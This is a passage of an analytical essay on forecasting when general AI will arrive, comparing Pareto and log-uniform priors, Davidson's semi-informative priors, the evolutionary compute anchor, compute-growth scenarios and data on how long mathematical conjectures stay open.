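A cutoff of 200 years gives nearly the same answer as a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Raising the cutoff y beyond 1,000 years changes the forecast slowly, because y enters only through a logarithm. The hazard climbs steeply near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 100 years, it is 4% a year after 70 years of failure, 10% after 90 and 20% after 95. Davidson warned that an arbitrary end-point gives an arbitrary chance of success, and that the probability falls abruptly to zero there.

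A slow but sure method, as in Cotton-Barratt's example, also sets an upper cutoff, but it changes the prior differently from the edge of a box. Suppose the sure method takes ten times the effort z spent so far. All the probability above 10z then moves to a spike at 10z, because people could always fall back on the sure method. The chance of an earlier success stays the same.

If we instead learned that D is below 10z for some other reason, we would delete the tail and scale up the rest, which raises the chance of early success. With α = 1, only 10% of the probability lies above 10z, so the difference is small. The next doubling of effort has a 50% chance of success with a spike and 56% with a deleted tail. But a forecaster who doesn't know the scale has a much heavier tail, and at α = 0.1 the chances are 7% with a spike and 33% with a deleted tail. So it matters a great deal whether an upper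 bound on the difficulty of general AI comes from a fallback method or from evidence that the problem is easier than we thought.

### Evolution as an upper bound

Nobody has a convincing upper bound on the number of years that general AI will take. The best-known candidate is a bound on computation rather than years. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so a search that used as much computation as evolution did might also produce general intelligence.

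In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated this amount in a draft report on how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system. Her estimate was about 10^41 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it covers the brains of all animals from the first with neurons to modern humans. The report uses several comparisons with biology, which Cotra called anchors, and she gave this one only 10% of the weight in her final average.

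Other writers have given the evolutionary anchor more importance as a limit than Cotra gave it as a forecast. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, accepted the basic argument and wrote that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the whole method as a way of setting limits, though he agreed with critics about most of its specific weaknesses.

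Even people who accept the figure disagree about how much probability should lie below it. In one model, Davidson gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by the time training a single system used that much computation, an estimate he intended to be conservative. In another model in the same report, he used the figure as the upper end of a log-uniform range and left a 20% chance that general AI needs more.

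Sempere's objection is that the estimate counts what happened in the animals' brains but leaves out the world they lived in. Anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate an environment too, with enough detail for intelligence to be worth having. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of the criticisms, collects several estimates of this extra cost:

| Objection | Estimated total |
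|---|---|
| Cotra's original figure | 10^41 FLOP |
| Sempere's estimate for the environment (5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP extra) | 10^41 FLOP |
| Simulating the whole Earth, using thermodynamics to set the cost | 10^45 FLOP |
| Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10^60 FLOP |
| Evolution may have been lucky | 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP |

The molecular figure is surely far too high an estimate of the computation needed to evolve intelligence, since an animal's survival rarely depends on the position of single molecules. We don't know how crude a simulated world can be and still produce intelligent life. In the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one commenter also doubted that rerunning evolution would have to use a larger share of its computation on the environment than other ways of training an AI.

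The objection about luck is harder to answer. We could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence doesn't show that this outcome is likely. If only one suitable planet in N gets that far, a single rerun of evolution would probably fail, and a success might take up to N times as much computation as the original estimate. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises this problem, and its author granted in the discussion that the computation needed probably rises more slowly than N. But he didn't see how an amount that keeps growing with N could set a limit, because N is unknown and could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe. If he is right, the scale of the upper cutoff is also unknown.

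Physics does limit the other part of the calculation, which is how much computation evolution can have done on Earth. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, and the Earth can only radiate so much heat. The same post uses these two facts to cap that computation. We can't infer from this cap how often evolution would succeed.

Disputes about where the range should end matter less for the next few years than the gaps between the proposed limits suggest. Suppose we count from GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that had used the most computation of any AI system by September 2020, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP according to Davidson. With a log-uniform distribution that ends at 10^41 FLOP, the next tenfold increase has a 5.7% chance of success. Ending at 10^45 lowers this to 4.6%, and even 10^60 only lowers it to 2.7%. The forecaster's confidence that the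 limit is real matters more, as does the choice between deleting the probability beyond the limit and placing it at the limit. The evolution argument describes a fallback method, so it mainly supports placing the probability at the limit. It is also some evidence that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, but the objection about luck weakens that evidence.

To turn a limit on computation into a date, we also need to know how fast computation is growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms). We have therefore been approaching any such limit faster than either expected.

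### Leaving room for "never"

Both distributions assume that enough effort eventually succeeds, so a forecaster who thinks that general AI may be impossible has to set aside some probability, q, for that case. The chance that the problem remains unsolved at effort d is then

q + (1 − q) × (z/d)^α,

where q is the forecaster's judgement today, after z units of failure. The curve levels off at q instead of falling to zero. The table counts from 1956 to the end of 2026, with α = 1.

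| Chance that general AI is impossible, judged at the end of 2026 | Success in the next ten years | Median further wait | Still unsolved after 700 years in total | After 7,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 70 years | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 88 years | 19% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 117 years | 28% | 21% |

If we set aside 10% or 20% of the probability in case the problem is impossible or the cutoff is wrong, the forecast for the next decade barely changes, but the share set aside accounts for nearly all of the probability in the far tail. Setting it aside can also remove the steep rise in the hazard near an upper cutoff. For a log-uniform distribution that ends at 700 years, the hazard after 690 years of failure is about 10% a year, because little of the range is left. If we set aside 20% today, the hazard at that point is only about 0.25% a year, because the forecaster is by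 then almost sure that the problem is impossible or the cutoff was wrong.

Davidson set aside 10% in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one, judged as of 1956, and then updated these figures for the years of failure since. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure weren't surprising, so an initial 20% grew to only 23% by 2020. Setting aside that 20% lowered the chance of general AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

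With a pure Pareto distribution, the same update depends heavily on the lower cutoff. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 10% chance that general AI is impossible and put the other 90% on a Pareto distribution with α = 1. If the lower cutoff was one year, 70 years of failure raise the probability of impossibility to 89%, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 1.4%. With a cutoff of ten years, the probability of impossibility rises to 44% and the ten-year chance is 7%. With a cutoff of 50 years, the figures are 13% and 10.8%. The forecaster can avoid this by judging the chance of impossibility today, using everything now known, instead of guessing what it should have been in 1956 and updating.

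Davidson gives impossibility a small probability mainly because most experts regard general AI as feasible in principle and because humans are already generally intelligent systems. The existence of humans is strong evidence that physical matter can produce general intelligence, but weaker evidence that general AI is possible under his full definition, which also requires the machine to cost no more than a human doing the same work. He also raised the probability of impossibility to cover the belief that general AI needs so many separate achievements that there was practically no chance of finishing them within 100 years. For a forecast of the next few decades, a problem that needs 100,000 years of work is much the same as an impossible one.

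## Does it matter whether effort is counted in years, researchers or computation?

If nobody has built general AI by the end of 2026, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and effort counted from 1956 gives a 12.5% chance of success by the end of 2036. Measuring effort in months instead of years gives the same probability.

The answer changes if we count researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year of work by one person. If the total grows by 11% a year, it will be 2.8 times as large after ten years, and with α = 1 the chance of success is 65%. (Figures in this section that have no named source are illustrative calculations.)

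### When a change of unit does no harm

A scale-invariant prior gives the same forecast in two units when one is a fixed multiple of the other. Counting in months instead of years therefore makes no difference, but counting the amount of research can, because that amount varies from year to year. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, and supposes there might have been ten researchers in 1956. On those numbers, the field did about 2,000 times as much work in 2019 as in its first year.

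Some changes of this kind leave the distribution Pareto and alter only its exponent. For example, if the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the years since 1956, total effort would have grown with the square of that time. A Pareto distribution over effort with exponent α would then be a Pareto distribution over years with exponent 2α.

If the number of researchers grows exponentially, a forecaster can't have a Pareto distribution over both years and researcher-years. The doubling time is a second time scale, and the argument from dimensional analysis works only with one. The forecaster therefore has to decide which quantity they are ignorant about.

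### Exponential growth gives a constant hazard

Let z be the total effort so far, and suppose that it grows at a continuous rate g, so that it reaches z × e^(gt) after t more years. (The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 11% growth means g = 0.104.) Putting this total into the Pareto formula gives

P(no success within t years) = (z / (z × e^(gt)))^α = e^(−αgt).

The effort so far cancels, leaving an exponential distribution with a constant hazard of αg per year. The hazard per unit of effort, α/z, falls as total effort z rises, but the effort added each year, gz, rises in the same proportion.

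With a log-uniform distribution that ends at y, the same step gives

P(no success within t years) = 1 − gt / ln(y/z).

The probability of not yet having succeeded falls in a straight line over time, so the log-uniform prior over effort becomes a uniform distribution over dates, as in Cotton-Barratt's case of steadily growing funding. Judged from today, the chance of success is g/ln(y/z) in each year until effort reaches y. If years pass without success, the chance for the next year rises, because fewer years remain.

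A heavy-tailed prior over effort is no longer heavy-tailed over calendar time if effort grows exponentially. The largest α that passes Cotton-Barratt's test for not knowing the order of magnitude is 0.155. A forecaster who applies a Pareto prior with this α to calendar years gets a median wait of about 6,000 years from 2026 and an 87% chance that the problem is still unsolved after a century. If they apply it to researcher-years that grow by 11% a year, the median wait is 43 years and the chance of no success within a century is 20%. The median total effort required is still 88 times the effort so far, but growth would supply that much within those 43 years. The average effort required is still infinite, but the average wait is 62 years.

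The table gives the chance of success in the year after 2026 if the forecaster uses the same α for each measure of effort.

| Measure of effort | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, 70 so far | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 9.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Training computation, growing fivefold a year | 80% | 55% | 22% |

The 80% isn't credible, because the same prior would have given 80% for every recent year in which computation grew fivefold. A forecaster who favors α = 1 when counting effort in years can't simply use it for computation, where it expresses a different belief. If computation grows fivefold each year, a 5% chance per year requires an α of about 0.03.

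Growth in research effort also makes the start date matter less for a Pareto distribution over researcher-years. With 11% growth a year, researchers have done about half of all the work in the last seven years, and 77% of it since 2012. Starting the count in 2012 instead of 1956 therefore raises the hazard by only about 30%, while the same change multiplied the hazard by five when we counted years.

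The heavy tail returns when growth stops. Suppose the number of researchers levels off after a long period of steady growth. Total effort by then equals 1/g years of work at the final size of the field, or 9.6 years if growth was 11%. After s more years the hazard is α/(9.6 + s), which halves in about ten years and falls to a tenth of its initial value in about 86.

### Why Davidson counted percentage increases

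Davidson could have treated each researcher-year as one trial in his framework. Once the number of researcher-years is large, this gives a Pareto distribution over effort, and so a constant yearly hazard if effort grows exponentially. He rejected this choice for two reasons. It concentrates the probability in a short period, so success after 50 years might look much more likely than success after 30 or 70. And after 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort without success, a forecaster would be as optimistic about the next year as before.

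The bunching comes mostly from his choice of one virtual success, which corresponds to α = 1. With 11% growth, this puts 80% of the probability within a 42-year period, or within a factor of 81 in effort. A smaller α would spread the probability out. His second objection holds for every α, but nobody could ever be in the position it describes, because 1,000 years of 11% growth would multiply effort by about 10^45. The milder version still has some force. A forecaster with α = 1 gives a century of failure under 11% growth only a 0.003% chance, and anyone who saw such a century should start to doubt that α was 1.

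Davidson's preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, and each increase has the same unknown chance p of producing general AI. If we knew p, our distribution over effort would be Pareto with α of about 100p. His prior over p is therefore a prior over α, and failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of α. This is the same method that turned an unknown constant hazard into a Pareto distribution over years, applied to the logarithm of effort.

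He gave an economic argument for this choice, using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The number φ describes how past progress affects present research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find.

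At φ = 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the percentage growth of technology. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, so Jones argued that φ must be below 1. Adding up progress over time then gives

A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ),

R is the total number of researcher-years and k is a constant. A 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage whatever the value of R. At φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%.

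The argument also assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of leading to general AI. Davidson granted that this assumption isn't trivial, because we could instead give the same chance to each absolute increase of a given size. He preferred percentages because he was uncertain about the required effort over many orders of magnitude, and absolute increases would concentrate that uncertainty in a few of them. He also had the impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each further 1% of progress. The evidence for φ < 1 is fairly good, but the assumption about percentages is a judgement about how to represent ignorance, and it doesn't follow from the economic model.

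### From 4% to 8%

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of 1% increases. Treating each 1% increase as a trial then gives a forecast of the same form as treating each year as a trial, but with more trials per year.

Davidson had to avoid counting growth twice, because the fields he used to set his yearly chance also had growing workforces. He took 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, his forecast for 2036 would have stayed at 4%. He preferred to measure its growth by the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had risen by 11.4% a year for two decades. He used 11%, which makes each calendar year count as about 2.5 typical ones.

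We can check the effect by hand. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, one virtual success and k typical years of progress per calendar year, the chance of general AI between 2020 and 2036 is approximately

16k / (N + 80k).

With N = 300, k = 1 gives 4.2% and k = 2.5 gives 8%, which matches his central estimate for researcher-years. Faster growth means more trials before 2036, but also more trials that have already failed. The chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however large k is, and this is the same figure Laplace's rule gave.

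The growth rate is uncertain. Davidson found sources that implied rates from 3% to 21% a year, which give forecasts from 3.2% to 11%. If typical fields grow at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, his central estimate falls to 5.1%.

Percentage trials also have a very heavy tail after growth ends. In one calculation, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 12.9% a year until about 2100 and then stay constant. This gave a 40% chance that general AI takes more than 150 years of effort, and a 32% chance that it takes more than 10,000. So if general AI hasn't arrived by the time growth stops, a forecaster using percentage trials would think it will probably not arrive for a very long time.

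### From 8% to 15%

For computation, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount ever used to train a single AI system. He would have preferred to use the total computation used in AI research, but found it harder to measure and forecast. The price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. He expected it to fall by two more by 2036, and considered two scenarios for the largest training run that year, one costing $100 million and the other $100 billion. He then used four methods to decide how much probability to assign to each increase.

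| Method | Chance by 2036, $100 million run | Chance by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research effort | 7.0% | 13% |
| Even chance by 10^24 operations | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance by 10^41 operations | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41, with 20% set aside | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

The first method relies on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, and total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore assumed that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computation.

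The other methods use estimates from biology. One is that a human brain performs 10^24 operations in 30 years of life. The log-uniform prior runs from 10^21 operations, the computation needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while debugging it, to 10^41, the estimate for evolution.

Giving equal weight to the four methods and the two budgets gives his central figure of 15%. Growth accounts for only part of the rise from 8%. The last two methods start the count at 10^21 operations, a level AI systems had passed only recently, so they include very little past failure. If the count started in 1956, the central estimate would be about 12%.

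Rapid growth in computation can also produce a much higher forecast even when the first-trial probability is very low. With a first-trial probability of 1/3,000, Davidson's forecast for 2036 is 0.52% if trials are calendar years. It is 8.1% if trials are measured in computation, assuming that one doubling of research is equivalent to only one doubling of computation and that spending reaches $100 billion. But forecasts based on computation are sensitive to how strongly failure counts. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers his high estimate for computation from 22% to 13%, if no weight goes to late starts.

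His lower budget already looks too cautious. A $100 million run at his projected 2036 prices would use about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, and the largest run with a published estimate had nearly reached that by 2025.

### A log-uniform over training computation

That run produced xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's September 2025 forecasting question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, cites the same estimate. Companies often keep these numbers private, so someone may have trained a larger model since.

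Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of computation between 5 × 10^26 and 10^41 operations. That range spans 14.3 orders of magnitude, so each one gets about 7%. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year.

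| Growth of the largest run | Chance of general AI in each year | Years to reach 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold a year | 5.4% | 18 |
| 5-fold | 4.9% | 20 |
| 4-fold | 4.2% | 24 |
| 3.4-fold | 3.7% | 27 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.0% | 98 |

The chances are judged before any of these years has passed. Starting from a run five times larger than Grok 4's would raise the 4.9% only to 5.1%. Assigning a 20% probability to general AI needing more than 10^41 operations would lower the 4.9% to 3.9%.

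The last row shows roughly what happens if spending on the largest run stops rising. Computation would then grow only as fast as its price falls. Davidson's figures imply a factor of about 1.5 a year from 1956 to 2020 and 1.3 a year from 2020 to 2036.

### Is it this decade or much later?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded, as the table suggests, that the probability of general AI arriving in a given year will be lower after 2030, which he loosely summed up as "this decade or bust". Training computation had grown more than fourfold a year, and Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that this can't continue past the decade because of limits on chips, power and the share of GDP that can go to training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where he expected the easy gains to run out.

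Suppose that the largest training run grows fivefold a year for five more years and 1.4-fold a year after that. Under the log-uniform prior, there is a 24% chance that general AI arrives in the first five years and only a 5% chance that it arrives in the next five. It takes almost 24 years of slow growth to add as much probability as the first five years did. The chance that general AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, drops from about 6% in the fifth year to 1.4% in the sixth.

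The size of this drop hardly depends on the upper limit of 10^41. For a Pareto distribution the hazard is αg, so it falls by the same factor as the growth rate g, about 4.8 here. Any broad, smooth prior over computation gives a similar result. Someone who rejects the evolutionary estimate can still accept Patel's argument.

However, the overall probability can be low even when the probability per year is high. In this example, 65% of the probability still lies more than 15 years ahead. Patel also called his own distributions very wide. His even-odds date for AI that learns on the job as well as a human does in any white-collar work was 2032, after the growth he described would have ended.

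The slowdown may also be gradual. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had contributed about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Removing a third of fivefold growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, leaves 2.9-fold, and the chance in the example becomes 3.3% a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but the data centers planned for those chips suggest continued but slower growth. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. An increase from 20 to 225 in two years is about 3.4-fold a year, the rate in the fourth row of the table. Companies can also spread a run over several sites or train for longer, so this rate isn't a firm limit.

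Better algorithms make the drop smaller. If we measure computation by what it can achieve, and algorithms keep improving at the ImageNet rate of about 1.7-fold a year, fivefold growth becomes 8.6-fold and 1.4-fold growth becomes 2.4-fold. The chance per year then falls from 6.5% to 2.7%, instead of from 4.9% to 1.0%. This result depends heavily on whether algorithmic gains also get harder. Patel expects them to, but that is much less certain than the limits on chips and power.

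### If a missing idea is the obstacle

Computation is the wrong measure if general AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. More chips would then allow bigger training runs but wouldn't produce general AI. Patel himself thought that models lacked an important ability, learning continually from practice. He compared instructing language models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models.

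Grok 4 gives the objection some support. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, it trained on more data than any earlier model but didn't perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. This is one model from one company, and a tenfold difference in computation may be too small to show much.

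Computation still matters despite this objection, because researchers also use it to look for ideas. Transformer reports that companies use a lot of computation on experiments to test training methods before committing to a long run. Measuring effort by the largest single run omits these experiments, which is a reason to prefer total computation, though Davidson found it too hard to measure. Even with plenty of computation, ideas can take time. Patel noted that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, although the method looks simple in hindsight.

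How much the objection changes the forecast depends on whether computation could be enough. Suppose first that a forecaster isn't sure, and gives equal weight to the log-uniform prior over computation and to Davidson's prior over calendar years, which gives about 0.3% a year. The combined chance starts at about 2.6% a year, and falls to about 0.7% in the sixth year if growth in computation slows after five. Including Davidson's prior almost halves the forecast for the next few years, but the chance still drops when growth slows.

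Now suppose that general AI needs both enough computation and a new idea, and that the two are independent. Patel gives even odds that AI will learn on the job by 2032, which implies about a 39% chance within five years if the chance per year is constant. Multiplying this by the 24% for computation gives a just under 10% chance of general AI within five years of fast growth. If the idea were as hard to find as Davidson's calendar-year prior implies for general AI as a whole, the combined chance would be only 0.3%. A slowdown in computation would then make little difference, because the wait for the idea would cause most of the delay.

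## Do solved problems show how heavy the tail should be?

Any forecast from a Pareto distribution depends heavily on the tail exponent α, and the arguments from ignorance leave it open. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from problems that people had already solved. Mathematics is a good place to look, because mathematicians usually know when someone proposed a conjecture and when someone settled it. (Figures in this section that have no named source are illustrative calculations.)

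### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the mathematical conjectures it could find on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. The group updated the list in 2020, according to Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

Averaging solution times for only the settled conjectures would make mathematics look too easy, because the slow cases are more likely to still be open. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for studies that end while some patients are still alive. An open conjecture counts as unsolved up to its present age and then leaves the sample.

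Suppose mathematicians settled three conjectures after 20, 60 and 150 years, and two more are still open at ages 50 and 100. The first success, at 20 years, leaves 80% of the five open. The conjecture that is now 50 years old leaves the sample at age 50, so three remain when the next success comes at 60 years. That success cuts the share still open by a third, to 53%. If we had ignored the two open conjectures, we would have estimated that share at 33%.

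The resulting curve for the real conjectures closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which means that an open conjecture has about a 0.59% chance of being solved each year, whatever its age. Under a Pareto distribution over calendar years with α = 1, a conjecture that has been open for 10 years has an 83% chance of being solved in the next 50, and one that has been open for 400 years has an 11% chance. The fitted exponential gives both a 26% chance.

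The far end of the curve is weak evidence. Bergal warns that the last hundred years contain few data points. The fit also leaves out the final point, at 750 years, because the estimated share still open there was zero and the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero. The estimator always reaches zero if mathematicians have settled the conjecture that lasted longest, as it would at 150 years in the example, so the zero doesn't mean that they settle every conjecture within 750 years.

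### From a yearly rate to a tail exponent

The constant yearly rate doesn't rule out a heavy tail over effort. If effort grows exponentially, a Pareto distribution over effort gives a constant hazard of αg per year, where g is the continuous growth rate. So if h is the yearly rate at which conjectures fall,

α = h / g.

As a stand-in for g, we can use the 4.3% yearly growth in US researchers that Davidson used for typical fields, which is a continuous rate of 0.042. Then α = 0.0059/0.042, or about 0.14, so each doubling of effort settles about 9% of the open conjectures.

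The formula is slightly different if we count effort from the day someone proposes the conjecture. Suppose that work on it starts at w researcher-years per year and grows at rate g. After t years, the total is Z = w(e^(gt) − 1)/g, so e^(gt) = 1 + gZ/w. The chance that the conjecture is still open is e^(−ht), which becomes

P(D > Z) = (1 + gZ/w)^(−h/g).

This is a shifted Pareto distribution, the same family as Davidson's. The shift equals 1/g years of work at the starting pace, or about 24 years here, so a quick proof is unlikely even though the far tail is heavy.

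An α of 0.14 just passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, so it would suit a forecaster who doesn't know the order of magnitude of the difficulty. But this value depends on the growth rate, which nobody has measured for these conjectures.

| Yearly growth in effort on a conjecture | α | Chance that the next doubling of effort settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.30 | 19% |
| 4.3% | 0.14 | 9% |
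| 8.6% | 0.07 | 5% |

The 4.3% growth rate may be too high for two reasons. It covers American researchers of all kinds between 1930 and 2014, while some of the conjectures are centuries old. The number of conjectures has also grown, so each may get a smaller share of mathematicians' attention. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year and the number of open conjectures by 3%, effort per conjecture grows by only about 1.3%, and α rises to 0.47. If effort per conjecture doesn't grow at all, the data show a constant chance of success per unit of effort, and there is no power law.

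The forecast for general AI also depends on whether we carry over the hazard or α from mathematics. A hazard of 0.59% a year gives a 6% chance of success in ten years. An α of 0.14, combined with 11% yearly growth in AI researchers, gives 14%. We can't determine which is right from the data, because they come from a single field with its own growth rate.

The yearly rate may also have changed since 2020. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked for changes in the pace of discovery in several fields. Its report *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematical discovery has sped up somewhat, though this is hard to measure objectively and the conclusion covers only public results. A faster rate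 wouldn't necessarily change α. If AI systems do the work of extra mathematicians, h and g both rise, and their ratio could stay the same.

### Can problems differ enormously in the chance per doubling?

Another argument, based on intuition, is that α can't vary much between problems. A 10% chance of success per doubling of effort, which corresponds to α = 0.15, can serve as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so even a thousandfold increase in effort would give only about a 10% chance of solving it. That seems too pessimistic for most solvable problems, including very hard ones such as starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved in the next doubling, and few important problems are that easy. On this view, the tractability of nearly all the problems we would seriously consider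 is within a factor of ten of the baseline.

The log-uniform distribution shows why tractability varies so little. If the possible difficulties cover six orders of magnitude instead of three, the chance of success from the next doubling falls only from 10% to 5%. It would fall to 1% only if they covered 30 orders of magnitude.

Critics asked whether this argument assumes its conclusion, since it starts from the idea that each doubling solves a similar share of a problem. The reply was that the assumption is about a single problem, while the conclusion compares different problems. That is fair, but the assumption still needs support. One reason offered for it is the steady rate at which mathematicians settle conjectures, so the argument is not independent of the data above.

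The assumption also fails when we know something about what the work requires. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would almost certainly not have vaccinated the world, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. Another exception is a problem that nobody knows how to approach. Physicists can't usefully double their effort on teleportation, because they don't know where to begin and the laws of physics may forbid it.

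Suppose a high-school student has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. Some people would give at least a 1% chance that another 100 hours will solve it, because the student might find a trick. But if the student has tried every method they know and can't learn new ones, a lower figure is reasonable. AI research is more like a student who can keep learning, since thousands of people are developing new methods. This supports a chance of success above 1% for each doubling of effort, which rules out only values of α below about 0.015.

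A forecaster also shouldn't replace this spread of possibilities with one best guess of the difficulty. If we knew exactly how much effort a problem needed, an extra 10% would either solve it or make no difference. If the difficulty is log-uniform over three orders of magnitude, an extra 10% adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success, anywhere within the range. A forecaster who relies on a best guess and expects the world's effort to fall just short of it will therefore overestimate what a final push can achieve. Relying on one number can also produce a false date. Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years, and adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031, but the median doesn't show how far the other cases lie from it.

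### What Davidson's reference classes say about the tail

Davidson used his reference classes mainly to set the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, the 75-year median would suggest a probability of about 1/76. His conservative estimate of 1/300 implies a median of 299 years, so his allowance for failed projects and other doubts makes the median wait about four times as long.

He also had a lower limit. A first-trial probability of 1/3,000 gives general AI about a 3% chance of arriving within a century of sustained work, which he thought too low for a serious scientific field pursuing one of its central aims. He pointed out that scientists have made major advances in physics, chemistry, medicine, transport, energy and other areas. These advances are a reason to reject very small chances of success, but they don't determine the shape of the tail.

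The class of technologies that transformed work and society is even less informative about the tail. It contains two events, from which we can estimate a rough average rate if we assume, as Davidson did, that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. They can't show whether the hazard falls as a search goes on.

The tail exponent in his framework is the number of virtual successes, v. He credited the philosophers Hájek and Strasser with connecting this number to the reference classes. If general AI clearly belongs to one class whose members are about equally difficult, we should be confident about the yearly chance of success and use a larger v. If it might belong to several classes that differ from one another, or if the members of each class vary a lot, we should use a smaller v.

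We can roughly check his preferred range of 0.5 to 1 for v against his own estimates of the yearly chance, which run from 1/3,000 to 1/50, a factor of 60. The middle 80% of the probability covers a factor of about 22 in the yearly chance if v is 1, and about 170 if v is 0.5. His estimates therefore fit his range if we treat them as the ends of an 80% interval. That is generous, because they came from his judgement about a few weak arguments, not from measurements of how much technologies differ.

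### Counting insights instead of years

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to measure progress in AI by its technical insights. It compiled a dated list of them, reaching back to China's Han dynasty, and built a forecasting model from the list. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance that lets a system do more without using more resources. The model is based on the assumption that general AI needs more of these insights, and that more computing power alone won't be enough.

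According to Epoch AI, the model uses the insights that the researchers judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 design that lets a neural network retain information over long sequences. It fits a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 to get the number of new insights per year. The user then chooses a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights already found, or uses a Pareto distribution.

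Under the Pareto option, if people have found n insights so far, the chance that general AI needs more than k in total is (n/k)^α. The number of insights grows at a steady pace, so this is almost the same as a Pareto distribution over calendar years. The list determines the pace, but the user still has to choose α.

In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after 3000. As a simple check, suppose all the insights came after 1945 and the forecast starts in 2022. The 15% figure then implies an α of about 0.23, which puts the median around 3500. These long waits come from a heavy tail that can't be confirmed from the list itself.

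The forecast depends as much on the assumption that insights accumulate linearly as on the tail. Epoch AI notes that this assumption may be too optimistic, if researchers found the easiest insights first, or too pessimistic, if growing investment speeds up discovery. If the total number of insights instead grew by 4.3% a year, with the same α of 0.23, the chance of success by 2100 would be 53% rather than 15%. Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of their total weight when they compared five forecasting models.

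### The problems that are missing from the list

A list of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones, and this matters more when the tail is heavier. Suppose that difficulty in years follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.14 and a minimum of one year. The median difficulty is then 141 years. After 300 years of work on every problem, people will have solved 55%, and the median time among the solved ones will be only 10 years. A forecaster who took that 10 years as the median for all problems would estimate α at 0.30, about twice the true value.

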